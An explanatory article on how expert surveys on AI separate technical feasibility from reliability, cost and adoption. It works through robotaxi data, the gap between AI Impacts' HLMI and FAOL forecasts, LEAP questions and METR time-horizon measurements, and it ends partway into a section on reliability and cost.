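# How expert surveys forecast the reliability, cost and adoption of AI alongside its technical feasibility

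## What it means to forecast use as well as possibility

In expert surveys on artificial intelligence, researchers ask people who know the field to put dates or probabilities on future developments. Most of these surveys have covered when a machine will first be able to reach milestones such as writing a hit song or proving a new theorem. Some researchers now also ask how reliably AI will do a task, what it will cost, and how much people will use it. An expert can give a near date for one of these developments and a distant date for another without contradiction. A reader who sees only the headline ("experts expect AI to do X by 2035") cannot tell which one the experts meant.

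### One taxi ride, four questions

For ride-hailing trips in cars with no human driver, we can ask whether any system can make such a trip at all, whether it can do so as safely as a person, whether it can do so as cheaply, and what share of all ride-hailing trips these cars make. Such cars already exist, so each question has at least a partial answer.

Driverless taxis have been technically possible for some time. The World Economic Forum (2025) considered it settled that robotaxis had shown the technology works, with large fleets running in selected American and Chinese cities. A single successful trip is enough to show that a car can drive itself, and the best person to ask beforehand is an engineer who knows the sensors and the software. However, today's driverless taxis are "Level 4" vehicles on the industry's standard scale of driving automation, meaning they need no human intervention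 but work only under limited conditions. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) describes them as services inside mapped boundaries, as opposed to cars that can go anywhere. The question of when a car will drive itself wherever a person can is therefore still open.

In these surveys, a task is *technically feasible* if someone could build an AI system that does it, whether or not anyone uses the system. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents to call a task feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get it working in under a year, and to ignore whether the laboratory would want to. A task can therefore be feasible before anyone has demonstrated it, and can stay undone indefinitely if no one chooses to build the system.

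Showing that a robotaxi is safe takes far more evidence than showing that it can complete a trip. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) relays figures from Waymo, the Google affiliate that runs the largest American robotaxi service. They put the rate for human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 265,000 miles. A robotaxi five times as dangerous as a person would therefore most likely complete its first thousand trips without hurting anyone, and an observer of those trips would learn almost nothing about its safety. Waymo's own rate was 0.67 per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities up to June 2026. That is about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had a little over a thousand. The comparison is the company's own, but over that many miles, chance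 is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

A self-driving car can be as safe as a human driver but less dependable. Waymo suspended its San Antonio service in 2026 over the cars' performance around flooding, resumed it in September after software updates, and opened it to all riders in October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). A crash rate per mile leaves out the suspension, because it doesn't count the rides that parked cars fail to give. *Reliability* is how dependably a system does a task that it can do at all, and anyone who wants to forecast it first has to choose what counts as a failure. Surveys usually set a *reliability threshold*, the success rate that a system must reach before a milestone counts as met. Crash statisticians and fleet operators know the most about a car's reliability, and they may not be the people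 who know how to build the car.

Cost is less clear, because a forecast has to specify which cost it means and what that cost is compared with. The Eno Center for Transportation points out that robotaxi companies spend heavily up front on vehicles and digital infrastructure, while a human driver with a personal car has quite different expenses. The cost per mile also depends on which miles are counted. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state regulator data that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger. If exactly half were empty, each mile with a passenger would have to cover the cost of two miles of driving. Human ride-hailing drivers also drive empty miles, so a fair comparison needs their figure too. The fare does not settle the question, since a company can sell rides at a loss to win customers. Survey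 questions specify the comparison with a *cost condition*, under which a capability counts only if it costs no more than a stated amount, often the pay of a human doing the same work.

The remaining measure is the share of trips. Hubbard gives 1,528,823 driverless rides in California for September 2026, about 51,000 a day. There is no official count of ride-hailing trips nationwide, but Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, estimate roughly 13.6 million a day in 2024. California's driverless rides equal about 0.4% of that total. The national driverless share must be higher, because Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by September 1, 2026, but how much higher is hard to determine. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, notes that the company does not disclose its exact fleet sizes. The four million in his title, which he poses as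 a question, would be about 1%. Either way, driverless rides were still a very small part of the market in late 2026, although the task was plainly possible by 2025. This kind of quantity is called *adoption*, the share of people, firms, work hours or transactions that actually use AI for something. Forecasting the adoption of driverless cars requires knowing about permits, factory output, investors' patience and whether riders like the cars.

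Passengers were taking driverless taxis in large numbers while, according to the World Economic Forum, high costs were still slowing deployment. The four answers therefore don't always arrive in the order possible, safe, cheap, common. Because much of the expense is fixed, each additional trip lowers the average cost per trip, so the date at which a robotaxi becomes cheaper than a human driver depends partly on how many people are already riding. A forecaster can't simply estimate that date and then add a few years for adoption.

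### Counting tasks by their use

A forecast can be called "deployment-weighted" if its outcome counts each task by how much people use AI for it, though the term is not established. If a total, such as all ride-hailing trips, is divided into groups, the deployment-weighted figure is the sum of *w* × *u* over all the groups, where *w* is each group's share of the total and *u* is the fraction of that group that AI actually handles. A feasibility count uses the same formula but replaces *u* with 1 where AI could do the task and 0 where it couldn't.

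An invented example shows how far feasibility and use can differ. Suppose robotaxis could handle every trip in a set of cities that account for 30% of the country's rides, and none elsewhere, but carry one passenger in twenty in those cities. The feasibility count is 30%, while the deployment-weighted figure is 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5%. An expert who forecast either number correctly would look badly wrong to someone who was expecting the other.

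### Who needs which answer

Which forecast matters depends on the decision being made. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report that language models mostly drafted and people then checked, separates three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it is built into widely used products; and it has measurable effects on society. The report advises governments to tie safety and security measures to the first stage, and to let labour and education policy follow the economic effects, which leave more time to watch and adjust.

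It makes sense to forecast both, because different decisions depend on different forecasts. Someone who evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, has to care about the first system that can do it, because one group with one such system can do a great deal of harm even if the system accounts for almost none of the world's network traffic. A labour ministry needs to know how many bookkeepers' hours will go to software, in which years, and whether the change will be slow enough for people to retrain. Knowing that some laboratory could automate bookkeeping if it tried is of little use to the ministry. In the taxi example, a vehicle safety regulator needs crash rates, and a city deciding how much kerb space to set aside for pick-ups needs the share of trips.

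The ministry needs a separate forecast of use because there is no typical delay it could add to the capability date. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption. They also cite ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Neither example is a clean measure of the gap between possibility and use, since the factory figure starts from adoption and the ChatGPT figure includes people who tried it only once or twice.

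Even specialists confuse feasibility with adoption. The RAND report says that the "full automation of labor" question in a well-known survey requires economic deployment, although the survey's instructions were to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues, who wrote the question, suspect that some of their respondents may have made the same mistake. They also concede that AI researchers may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape AI's path. These limitations matter much more for predicting what a taxi company's customers will do than for predicting what a laboratory could build.

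### The vocabulary of a forecast

A *forecast question* names an event or a quantity, a date, and a way to find out the answer. For example, Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of US ride-hailing trips would be in vehicles at Level 4 or above in 2027 and 2030.

A single number for an uncertain quantity like that doesn't show how unsure the respondent is. Researchers can instead ask for a *quantile forecast*, in which the respondent gives the values that they think the outcome has, typically, a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. A respondent who answers 2%, 5% and 12% (invented figures again) thinks there is a 25% chance that the share will be under 2%, a 50% chance that it will be under 5%, and a 75% chance that it will be under 12%.

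The *median forecast* of a group is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so a few extreme ones barely move it. The 50% value in one person's quantile forecast is also called a median. When a survey reports what "the median expert" expects, the figure is generally the median of these medians, the middle one of the experts' 50% values. It doesn't show how widely the experts disagree or how unsure each of them is.

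*Resolution* is the rule and the source used to settle a question. For the ride-hailing question, the organizers rely on credible reports, such as the major companies' financial reports, and if there are none they decide with help from at least three experts from outside the panel. This is harder than it sounds. To give respondents a starting point, the organizers estimated the current share at 0.27% "as of Q4 2024" by dividing about 36,000 Waymo rides a day by 13.6 million, but the Waymo figure came from April 2025 and the total from 2024. The mismatch makes little difference to a forecast for 2030, but it would matter more if the question had asked about the following year.

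*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated person gives a 20% chance to each of a hundred events, about twenty of them should happen. A single question isn't enough to judge calibration, and calibration is only part of skill. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but won't help people tell which days are more likely to be wet.

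A *superforecaster* is someone selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of the superforecasters Murphy and colleagues recruited had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency; the rest had done very well on a public forecasting site. They are generalists, and the hope is that their good habits in estimating probabilities carry over to subjects the experts know better.

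### The main surveys

The longest-running survey series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. It surveyed researchers with papers at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, mainly about when machines will be able to do various tasks and occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, held a tournament in 2022 in which superforecasters and subject experts spent several months debating long-run risks to humanity, including AI. Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that asks computer scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about both capability and adoption. LEAP had reached its eighth wave by June 2026, when the institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI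 Timelines*. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, runs shorter-range surveys in which people forecast end-of-year figures, including test scores and AI companies' revenue.

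## Questions that ask only whether AI could do it

The AI Impacts surveys come closest to measuring technical feasibility on its own. The second round, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), lists many tasks and describes success at each. One is to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Another is to handle a bank's phone calls as well as human operators do, without annoying customers more. As in the later rounds, a task counts as feasible if a leading laboratory could get it working within a year. For each task, some respondents are given three years and estimate the probability that it will be feasible by then, while others are given three probabilities and estimate the year for each.

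In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked each respondent about four of 39 tasks, which yielded around 250 estimates per task. For all but six tasks, the combined answers gave at least a 50% chance that AI could feasibly do the task within ten years. The survey's definition of feasible sets no limit on price, so a robot that folded shirts for $1,000 per shirt would count if a rich laboratory could get it working within a year.

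AI Impacts defines two milestones for AI that can do everything. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists once machines can, without human help, do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Full automation of labour* (FAOL) arrives once every occupation is "fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. In the form's wording, this means that for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more ..." than people. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

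By these definitions, FAOL can arrive without anyone losing a job. If engineers could build machines to do the work of every accountant, nurse and roofer better and at lower cost, the world would have reached FAOL even if every employer kept its staff.

### The cost condition in the definition

The words "more cheaply" add a cost condition to a feasibility question. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, had no such condition in their earlier survey, which defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the first AI Impacts survey, made that definition stricter by requiring machines to do every task, do it better than people, and cost less. They noted that surveys with the looser definition should therefore produce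 earlier dates, other things being equal.

The cost condition makes the answers harder to interpret. Suppose one respondent thinks machines will outperform people at everything by 2040 but will cost more than a salary until 2055. Another thinks machines won't outperform people until 2055 but will immediately cost less than a salary. Both should answer 2055, even though their technical forecasts are fifteen years apart. Respondents also aren't told whose wages the machine has to undercut, or whether development costs count.

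Cost also depends partly on use, as it does with robotaxis, so a respondent who takes "more cheaply" seriously can't ignore adoption altogether, even if the instructions say to. The 39 tasks have no cost condition, so a task date and the HLMI date don't measure quite the same thing.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

In all four surveys, respondents have forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet if an occupation is a complicated task, or a bundle of tasks, then machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

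| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years | Wait for FAOL as a multiple of wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 or 2138 | 75 or 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The FAOL date from the 2016 survey appears as both 2138 and 2136 because the 2018 paper gives the wait as 122 years in its text and 120 in its abstract. AI Impacts has since used 2136. Some accounts give 2059 as the HLMI date from the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues explain that they first reported this figure before making small changes to their code and data cleaning.

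AI Impacts collected its most recent answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it samples from. The 56-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL is the smallest so far, but it hasn't shrunk in proportion, since respondents still put FAOL about four times as far away as HLMI.

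AI Impacts puts the two questions to different people, so these dates don't show that individual researchers contradict themselves. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. But AI Impacts assigns people to the questions at random, so the two groups should have similar opinions. Chance is not a plausible explanation for such a large gap in the same direction four times in a row, so most of the gap must come from the difference between the questions.

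The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is far smaller at the early end. In 2023 the combined answers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years at the 50% mark. A fixed delay, such as thirty years for employers to catch up, would have produced the same gap at both marks.

This pattern could arise if some respondents gave extremely late FAOL dates while the rest answered much as the HLMI group did. AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the FAOL group gave the HLMI answers and the other half saw no chance of FAOL before 2200. The average would reach 10% when the first half's average reached 20%, which might take only a few extra years. It couldn't reach 50% before 2200 unless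 the first half's average reached 100%. The combined date of 2116 may therefore be one that few respondents would have chosen.

The very late dates are also partly a result of the method. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement. In 2022, respondents who gave probabilities for set years did so only for years up to 50 years ahead. For them, a date like 2164 comes from extending a curve more than 90 years past the last year for which they gave a probability.

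AI Impacts acknowledged in *2022 AI expert survey results* that its headline forecast "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL).

### Why the dates differ

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and according to Portfolio, the cause is still unclear after the 2024 results. Their 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey lists several possible causes, some of which fit the survey's results better than others.

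After testing the questions, Grace and colleagues think respondents may have taken "full automation of labour" (FAOL) to mean the day when machines actually do all the work. The wording makes this reading more likely, because some respondents had to say how likely it was that full automation "will happen", whereas HLMI only had to exist. However, the FAOL group was told twice to consider feasibility, not adoption, first at the start and again when they named a job they expected to be among the last automated.

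Respondents' answers about particular jobs don't look much like adoption forecasts either. In the 2016 survey they put the automation of truck driving 10 to 13 years away, depending on where they had studied, which would be very fast for replacing a whole industry's drivers. If respondents were forecasting adoption at all, many of them must have done so only on the last question.

The 2016 dates for AI researchers are better evidence. Respondents who had studied in North America expected the job of AI researcher to be automated in 124 years, yet their counterparts in the HLMI group expected machines to do every task, presumably including AI research, within 74 years. For respondents who had studied in Asia, the figures were 109 and 30 years.

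The AI researcher occupation alone accounts for about half of the gap between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) among the North Americans, and all of it among the Asians. Much of the gap therefore existed before respondents reached the words "full automation of labour", so misreading those words can't fully explain it. The Asian group also put FAOL at 104 years, five years before the automation of AI researchers, which the definitions rule out, so combined answers like these are not very coherent. By 2023 the date for AI researchers had moved earlier, so this evidence may be weaker for the later surveys.

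Going through a list of jobs could itself have made people more cautious. Before they get to FAOL, respondents give dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated and give a date for that too, so they already have a very hard case in mind. The HLMI group had no such preparation in 2022, because its question was in the first of the form's seven parts and the specific tasks were in the fifth.

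This seems a likely contributor, but the distorted answer may be HLMI rather than FAOL. Anyone forecasting when machines will do every task should think of the hardest one, and the HLMI group may not have done so.

The difference in assumptions about science looks like a less promising explanation of the gap. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people answering about FAOL were free to allow for wars and other disasters. Suppose that the chance of full automation by 2116 would be 80% (an assumed figure) without a disruption that stops AI progress for good. To bring this down to the 50% in the 2023 forecast, respondents would have to put the chance of such a disruption, *d*, at about 38%, since 0.8 × (1 − *d*) has to equal 0.5. They would also have to think of it unprompted. A temporary disruption would have to be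 even more likely. Some respondents may hold such a view, but it's hard to believe that it accounts for most of the gap.

Finally, people may not think of an occupation as a kind of task. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents might include physical work when they imagine automating occupations but leave it out when they imagine automating tasks. If physical work were the main obstacle, we would expect respondents to often name plumbers and roofers among the last jobs to be automated. In 2023 the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, health care practitioners and technicians with 56, and management with 49. Physical skill is important in some of these jobs, especially surgery, but it isn't what makes mathematics or management hard to automate. The combined forecast for wiring a new house, a physical task, was only 17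 years.

More plausibly, "task" suggests something narrow, with clear instructions and an end, while a job also involves noticing what needs doing and answering for the result. In 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years, but an AI researcher who only wrote papers someone else had specified would be doing only part of the job. This explanation fits the late dates for AI researchers and the votes for management. A less flattering explanation also fits: researchers think their own work is unusually hard to replace.

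### An experiment that could separate the causes

The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways at once, so repeating the survey won't reveal which difference matters. A split-sample experiment would give randomly chosen groups different versions of one question. To separate the explanations above, researchers would have to vary each of these independently:

- whether the question is about every task or every occupation
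- whether respondents first work through a list of examples, with the same work on the list in both cases
- whether the question assumes undisrupted science
- whether respondents also date actual adoption, so that they have somewhere else to put their doubts about employers and regulators

Two versions of each of the four features give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If the 2,488 people who answered either question in 2023 took part, each combination would get about 155 people. That is enough because every comparison can use the whole sample. For example, to measure the effect of the word "occupation", researchers would compare the 1,244 people who saw it with the 1,244 who saw "task", and the other features would be balanced between the two groups.

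If people who also dated adoption gave much earlier dates for feasibility, the adoption explanation would be largely right. If the gap remained when only the noun changed, the cause would be how people understand tasks and occupations. The causes could also interact, for instance if a list of jobs mattered only to people asked about occupations. Groups of 155 are too small to detect a subtle interaction like this, but the gap to be explained is large, at half a century or more.

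AI Impacts draws each respondent's tasks at random. In the 2022 form, the HLMI question came before the tasks, so the draw couldn't have affected people's HLMI dates and can't be used to test whether seeing harder tasks leads to later ones.

Even a perfect experiment would only explain the gap. It wouldn't tell us which date is closer to the truth.

### What feasibility-only questions are good for

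The main argument for leaving adoption out is that AI researchers know about AI. Sarma and colleagues list experts' direct knowledge of technical progress as the strength of this kind of survey. Grace and colleagues (2018) give a reason this knowledge could help with forecasting. They note that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that long-run progress in fields like computer hardware and solar energy has been impressively regular, and they saw similar trends in computer vision and game playing. Experts can extrapolate from those trends, but publishing at a machine learning conference doesn't give them a comparable feel for customers or regulators.

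A forecast of feasibility alone is also easier to build on. An economist can take the date and add her own assumptions about adoption, which she couldn't do if respondents had already included unknown assumptions of their own. AI Impacts has also asked for HLMI dates in nearly the same way since 2016. *FAQ*, Grace's guide to the survey's methods, describes the rounds as very similar, so new wording is not a good explanation for the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023.

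However, the answers don't seem to be purely technical judgements. The 44-year difference in 2016 between respondents who had studied in Asia and in North America is hard to explain by technical knowledge, since all of them had published at the same two conferences. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia still expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Citation counts and seniority, which should partly reflect expertise, didn't predict people's dates in 2016. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

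Feasibility forecasts are also very hard to settle. If a laboratory demonstrates a robot that folds laundry as the survey describes, the task was feasible by that date and probably somewhat earlier. If there is no demonstration, we learn very little, because perhaps nobody tried. We would have to know what the richest laboratories could do within a year if they tried, and they may not know themselves. Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 in the later surveys, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it. For the banking task, the most convincing evidence that a system annoys customers no more than people do would come from banks that use it, so settling the question would require adoption, which the question was meant to exclude. For HLMI, someone would have to check every task and its price.

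A feasibility date is also a poor guide to what AI will do to the economy. In *The AI expectations gap*, a survey note from the AI company Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Some people evidently expect AI to become capable of such a discovery without expecting it to be able to do most of their own work.

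Questions about a person's own job seem to be more informative. Sacher and colleagues found that American workers and Anthropic staff who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was very similar in the two groups. So beliefs about what AI can do are connected to beliefs about its effects, at least when people are asked about their own work. Whether unemployment actually rises as AI becomes able to do more of people's work depends on how many employers use it.

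## Adding a reliability threshold and a cost condition

An employer deciding whether to use an AI system needs to know how often it gets the work right and what it costs. A forecast of when the work becomes technically feasible covers neither, but survey writers can add a reliability threshold and a cost condition to the question. Either addition can move the forecast date by years, even among people who agree about how fast AI is improving.

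### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the evidence on how often AI succeeds comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and the AI usually takes several times less.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored each attempt as a pass or a failure.

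AI systems generally succeed less often on longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a falling curve to each system's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and *β* are numbers chosen to fit the results. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. *p* follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length.

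The curve is easier to work with as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are (*h*/*t*)^*β*, so every halving of the task length multiplies them by the same factor. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds are 4 to 1.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first horizon is 10.7 times as long as the second, or about 3.4 doublings. The odds of success rise from 1 to 4 over 3.4 halvings of task length, so each halving multiplies them by about 1.5.

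We can convert this gap into a delay. METR's January update (2026), which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Kwa and colleagues had found that the 80% horizon grows at about the same rate. At a little over four months per doubling, 3.4 doublings take about 14 months. Two forecasters could therefore agree about AI progress and still give dates about 14 months apart for "AI can do five-hour software tasks", because one meant 50% success and the other 80%.

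The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was unusually wide for Opus 4.5. For earlier models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which would mean a delay of eight to ten months at the same pace.

### Extending the curve to 99%

For many jobs, failing one time in five is far too often. If we extend the original Opus 4.5 curve to 99% success, the odds of success have to reach 99 to 1, which requires halving the task length about 11 times. That gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. At four months per doubling, the 99% horizon would take nearly four years to grow as long as Opus 4.5's 50% horizon.

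These numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because METR later enlarged its task suite and corrected a mistake that had made its curves too shallow. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reads the values from METR's data file, gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. The revision barely changed the 50% horizon but narrowed the gap between the two to 2.6 doublings. Extending the revised curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 46 seconds, nearly seven times the earlier estimate, and a delay of just under three years.

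METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains in its FAQ why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which accurate human completion times are hard to get. The estimate would also be very sensitive to broken tasks. The original suite had 66 tasks that take people 30 seconds or less. If one of them had a wrong answer key, a perfect system would score 98.5% on that group and appear to fall short of 99%.

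There is also little reason to trust the shape of the curve at that end, because the formula assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get very short, and AI systems sometimes fail trivial tasks. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) showed how much these failures matter by recalculating the horizons of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 50% horizon fell despite the better results because the curve no longer had to be shallow to allow for failures on easy tasks. If a system fails 2% of the time for reasons unrelated to task length, it has no 99% horizon.

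The 50% and 80% horizons follow similar trends, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. That is reasonable if failures on short and long tasks have the same causes. If failures on short tasks have other causes, such as misread instructions, they could persist while the 50% and 80% horizons keep growing.

Even the 80% horizon needs careful interpretation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and finds that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. The original estimate of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 is in this range, where a small improvement in success rate can lengthen the horizon a lot. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

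### The eight-hour question

In its LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute included a reliability threshold by asking when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public.

All three dates are later than METR's trend implies. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and reaching eight hours takes about 2.4 doublings. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. If it doubled every seven months, the slower pace Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, it would get there in the autumn of 2027. The horizon would have to double only about every 18 months to reach eight hours as late as the start of 2030.

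The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, but not immediately, since their median forecast for the end of 2026 was an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours. Eight hours is only 1.2 doublings from there. It seems odd to expect more than one doubling in eight months and then little more than one in the next three years. Some experts may have taken the eight-hour question more literally. Tasks of "eight hours or more" include tasks that take weeks, and a system with an 80% horizon of exactly eight hours would succeed less often on those.

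The length of the tasks is uncertain. METR's enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but METR had human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. METR found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours could actually take two hours or 32.

METR has since published harder tests, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented in November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If this is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon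 is six to eleven times shorter, as it was for Opus 4.5, then the 80% horizon would be about four to seven hours. That is a rough guess from a third-hand figure on a new set of tasks, but it is already close to eight hours.

### Work that a program can't mark

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a program that checks the result. Most jobs have neither, and the relationship between task length and success may be quite different for them.

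Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI output on over 3,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of work tasks. People with experience in each job judged whether a manager would accept the output without edits. The researchers estimate that the success rate on three- to four-hour tasks rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

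Task length had surprisingly little effect on success. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate from 60% to about 52%, whereas on the original METR curve for Opus 4.5, it would lower the rate from 60% to about 28%. The curve for job tasks is so flat that the 50% horizon would be about 30,000 times as long as the 80% horizon, so a time horizon isn't a useful summary. It makes more sense to forecast the success rate in a given year.

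If the pace continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 80% to 95% on most of these tasks by 2029, at barely acceptable quality. Near-perfect success would take several more years, possibly many. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.4 to 3.2 years, so going from 35% failure to 1%, about five halvings, would take 12 to 16 years. People who accept the same trend could therefore give answers a decade apart if one survey asks about 80% success and another asks about 99%. The quality standard matters too, since fewer outputs passed when the researchers required average or superior work.

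METR's November tests also included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam makes a related criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's figures on its own research work. By his reading, the 80% horizon for that work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. The software results are therefore a poor basis for a forecast about all office work, although these findings don't show that they are wrong.

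### LEAP's definition of AGI

In the same survey, LEAP asked about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a common name for AI that can do most of what people can do. The term has no agreed definition. LEAP used it to mean a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system's *inference cost*, the cost of running it after training, must also be no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

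The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century, so a person with these views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). The overall chance would reach 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

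LEAP's cost condition is much looser than AI Impacts' condition for high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to be cheaper than people. A system that outperformed a good lawyer but cost three times the lawyer's pay would count for LEAP but not for AI Impacts. Few firms would replace lawyers with such a system unless they highly valued its speed or quality. LEAP's condition also counts only inference costs, so a system could meet it even if training was very expensive.

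The definition uses the number 90 twice, once for how good the human competitor is and once for how many kinds of task the AI has to win. Neither number is a success rate. A system could outperform the professional on average and still occasionally make a disastrous mistake that the professional never would. Respondents must decide for themselves whether such a system "outperforms" the professional.

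### How reliability and cost interact

A fixed threshold such as 80% is convenient for a survey, but the success rate at which AI becomes worth using depends on what it costs to find the failures.

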